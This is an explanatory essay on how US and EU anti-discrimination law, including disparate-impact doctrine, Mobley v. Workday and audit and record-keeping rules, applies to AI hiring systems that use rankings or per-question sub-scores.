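The gap in pass rates is also stronger evidence than the gap in promotion rates. In a significance test, z is about −3.8 for the pass rates and +1.7 for the promotion rates. Chance could explain the Black candidates' higher promotion rate, but it is unlikely to explain their lower pass rate.

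A minimum sub-score in an AI hiring system works like Connecticut's test. If the payroll employer rejects everyone who scores below 5 on communication, and far fewer women than men reach 5, it can't defend the minimum by pointing out that women did well on the other questions. *Teal* is harder to apply to a weighted average, where a low communication score lowers an applicant's total but doesn't exclude her by itself. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the ruling covers this kind of scoring.

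### Which practice caused the gap?

Six years later, the Court considered broad judgements. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank used supervisors' opinions, without formal criteria, to choose a white candidate. According to the O'Connor Institute's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, the Court held that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective practices as well as standardised tests. Otherwise, an employer could escape liability for a biased test by adding a brief interview and leaving the final choice to a manager.

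Four justices added that someone who challenges a subjective process must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. A majority adopted this requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The workers there showed that an Alaskan salmon company's unskilled cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and its better-paid jobs mostly to white workers. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough and that the workers had to show the effect of each practice they challenged. To the objection that workers would struggle to prove this, the Court replied that federal guidelines required employers to keep relevant records.

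*Wards Cove* also made it easier for employers to justify their practices. Congress reversed that part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice, with an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), the process counts as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A case then has up to three steps:

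1. The claimant shows that a particular practice, or an inseparable process, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It doesn't have to justify a specific practice if it can show that the practice did not cause the disparity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

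### A ranking and a scorecard in court

A claimant can treat a one-step ranking as the particular practice, because a single request to a language model has no recorded elements to separate. She can compare how many men and women ranked high enough for an interview, and the employer then has to justify the ranking as a whole. If a recruiter chose from the top of the ranking and the employer saved both the ranks and the recruiter's choices, a court could examine the two steps separately. If the employer saved only the final decisions, the claimant could argue that the exception applies.

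The law can be read in two ways when a system records sub-scores. Each question may be a separate practice, in which case a claimant who challenges only the total may lose because she could have identified the question responsible. Or the questions may be parts of one test. A memorandum that Congress designated as the official legislative history on this point supports the second reading. Under the memorandum, a court may treat closely connected parts of the same criterion or test as one practice, such as height and weight requirements that together were meant to measure strength. A weighted average of four questions about one job resembles that example, whereas a separate minimum for one question looks more like the test in *Teal*. Until courts settle the matter, a careful claimant would challenge both the total and the question with the largest contribution.

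Separate questions are easier to challenge. In the earlier example of four questions, a claimant with the sub-scores can see that communication and culture fit account for most of the gap, so she knows which questions to challenge. She can also calculate the results under different weights, which helps her propose an alternative in the third step.

Narrow scoring questions are easier to defend for much the same reason. The employer can show that the skills question contributed only a tenth of the gap, and can support the experience question with an analysis of the job. With a ranking, the employer has to justify whatever the model responded to, and may not know what that was. An employer that expects few applicants to sue might still prefer to keep no sub-scores, since a claimant without them needs more data and expert help to get started. That is risky, because if she gets past the first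 step, the employer has less evidence for its defence.

Even complete sub-scores don't always identify one cause. In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn explain that causation is harder to prove when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices. Suppose an employer requires both unbroken employment and recent full-time work, and the same 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men fail both requirements. The women's impact ratio is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. Dropping either requirement alone would change nothing, so the employer could argue that neither one causes the gap. The sub-scores would at least show that the same people failed both, which the claimant could use to argue that the court should consider the requirements together.

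The law also limits how an employer may correct a gap. The 1991 Act prohibits adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't add 0.24 points to every woman's total, even if a correspondence test shows that having a woman's name lowers the total by that amount. It can rewrite or drop the faulty question for everyone.

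Testing scoring questions on past or invented applications is also legally safer than changing them after seeing who passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. It accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair before giving it.

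### Treating the whole algorithm as the practice

Some lawyers would treat the whole algorithm as the employment practice, whether or not its parts can be separated. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, took a similar approach in 2023 guidance that applied the usual test for adverse impact to an algorithmic tool's selection rates. The agency has since deleted that guidance.

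This approach suits a model whose inputs interact. Years worked and job dates may each have an innocent use yet together reveal an applicant's age, in which case no single input would explain the gap. The approach also matches what happens to applicants, who lose interviews because of the overall result and usually never see a sub-score.

But examining the algorithm only as a whole can protect a bad question. Suppose skills, experience and communication predict job performance well and culture fit doesn't predict it at all. The total score could still predict performance well enough for the employer to defend the algorithm, even though culture fit contributes to the gap between groups. And if women gained on skills what they lost on culture fit, the total would show no disparity, and the employer would in effect have the bottom-line defence that the Court rejected in *Teal*. Claimants should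 therefore be able to challenge the whole algorithm without losing the right to challenge a question that an employer can easily examine by itself.

### The four-fifths rule and the bottom line

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (eCFR, 1978) to explain how they would enforce the law. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, which Connecticut's test failed with a ratio of 0.68. A smaller difference than the rule requires can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

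Under the guidelines, an employer should evaluate each component of the selection process for a job if the total process has an adverse impact. If it doesn't, the agencies usually won't expect the employer to do so or take action over a single component, "including the separate parts of a multipart selection procedure". This rule, known as the bottom-line provision, has exceptions, such as for requirements that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs.

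The provision survived *Teal* because it describes how the agencies use their discretion, while *Teal* concerns what an individual can claim in court. An employer could therefore satisfy the agencies with its overall figures and still lose a private lawsuit over one test. Under the guidelines' record-keeping rules, most employers likewise have to keep figures for each component only if the total process has an adverse impact. If their total looks fair, they have no duty to keep the figures that would reveal opposite gaps in their sub-scores.

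### What changed in 2026?

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the Uniform Guidelines. According to a release from OPM, the federal government's personnel office, the opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions.

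The opinion would also change what each side has to prove. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* explains that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and aims disparate-impact claims at those with no plausible connection to the job. Under the 1991 Act, the employer has to prove the connection. If courts accepted the new standard, even a culture fit question might survive, since an employer can nearly always think of a plausible reason for one. Employers would also have less reason to keep evidence for each question.

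Former officials replied that the Supreme Court has applied both parts of Title VII for decades without finding a conflict between them. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. Morenoff (2026) praises the constitutional argument but objects that the opinion does not reconcile its narrower version of disparate impact with the text of Title VII. The opinion guides the executive branch, but it doesn't bind courts and can't repeal a statute.

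OPM acted on it by removing references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures.

The EEOC plans to rescind its own version of the guidelines in two parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency expected to issue a final rule withdrawing the interpretive part in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The record-keeping part would go through a slower process that requires public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. No final rule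 had been reported by early December.

Even a final rule would leave the three steps of the 1991 Act in place, and private claimants and state agencies could still sue. Employers would lose an agreed method of showing that a selection procedure is job-related, which, as the National Law Review points out, courts had long accepted. Courts may continue to use the method's principles. The record-keeping change could matter more for auditing, because the Court in *Wards Cove* relied on those records when it told workers to identify a particular practice. If employers stop keeping them, claimants will find it harder to identify the cause of a gap, but they will also have a better argument that the process can't be separated into parts.

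### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on AI hiring depends partly on whether to examine the parts or the whole. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He and three other named applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. The court has not decided whether the tools do.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The court therefore treated the system as a whole at this early stage. The legal standard was low, and finding the claims similar enough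 to proceed together does not establish that the system caused a disparity.

More than 15,000 people have joined the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, which mostly concern the differences between the parts. The case covers three features. One compares a resume with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

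An auditor could use records of the scores to settle that last point for each applicant and to compare the three features, which may have different gaps or none.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer. If a feature raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 90% to 95%, it would halve their chances, yet nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence. A useful comparison needs rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data obtained for the case contain no ages.

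The age claim also lacks the exception for inseparable processes, which Congress added to Title VII in 1991 but not to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims, so the claimants have a particular reason to present the whole recommendation system as one specific practice. Judge Lin has ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

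In June, the judge let claims under California law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that the applicants had adequately alleged that Workday designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, a company that acts for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct. The judge also accepted new allegations that an algorithm might treat medical leave, or a pattern consistent with treatment and recovery, as a proxy for illness. A narrow question about unbroken employment could raise the same issue. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

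### Rules that require records or audits

Lawsuits look back at past decisions, but some newer rules also require employers to test a system or keep records while they are using it. None of the following rules requires an employer to divide a judgement into narrow questions:

| Rules | What they require | Effect on sub-scores |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A yearly audit of the tool's output | No duty to record or test them |
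| California, civil rights rules | Keeping data from automated systems for four years | An employer that has them must keep them |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Logs, documentation and explanations | Useful evidence, but no explicit duty to create them |

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, using the selections or scores that the tool produces. The auditor tests "culture fit" if a vendor sells it as a separate score, but can ignore it if it is one of four hidden inputs to a total. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

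The city's method can also make a gap look smaller than it is at the employer's cutoff. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.40 points, the women's impact ratio was 0.46 at a cutoff that 10% of men reached. With equal numbers of men and women, 58% of men and 42% of women score above the overall median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.73. The audit may also combine data from several jobs or employers, which can hide gaps in particular positions, as it did at pymetrics. Employers who break the law can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

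California's civil rights rules on automated systems took effect in October 2025. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results, though the rules don't require an annual audit. This gives employers a reason to trace gaps and correct them. Employers must also keep a system's inputs and outputs, so the duty should cover sub-scores. An employer that uses a one-step ranking has only the ranking and its inputs to keep.

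Separate California privacy rules will give many applicants the right to ask how an automated system used their information, with compliance due from January 2027. An employer that has a score for each question and a formula can answer more precisely than one that has only a ranking.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. An amendment postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *National Law Review*, July 2026). Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, build in automatic logging and give employers enough information to interpret the output. Employers will have to retain the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify that logs must include the sub-scores, although an employer would struggle to investigate a faulty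 total without them.

Asking narrow questions is unlikely to exempt a hiring system from these duties. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data, but not systems that profile people. A model that scores Nadia Brandt's team management is evaluating her, even if the question is narrow. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and a scorecard would supply many of those elements.

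Older European law already gives employers a reason to keep records. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's highest court considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how the employer had applied its criteria. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In 2012, the court applied a weaker version of this idea to hiring. It held that Galina Meister, a rejected software developer, had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.
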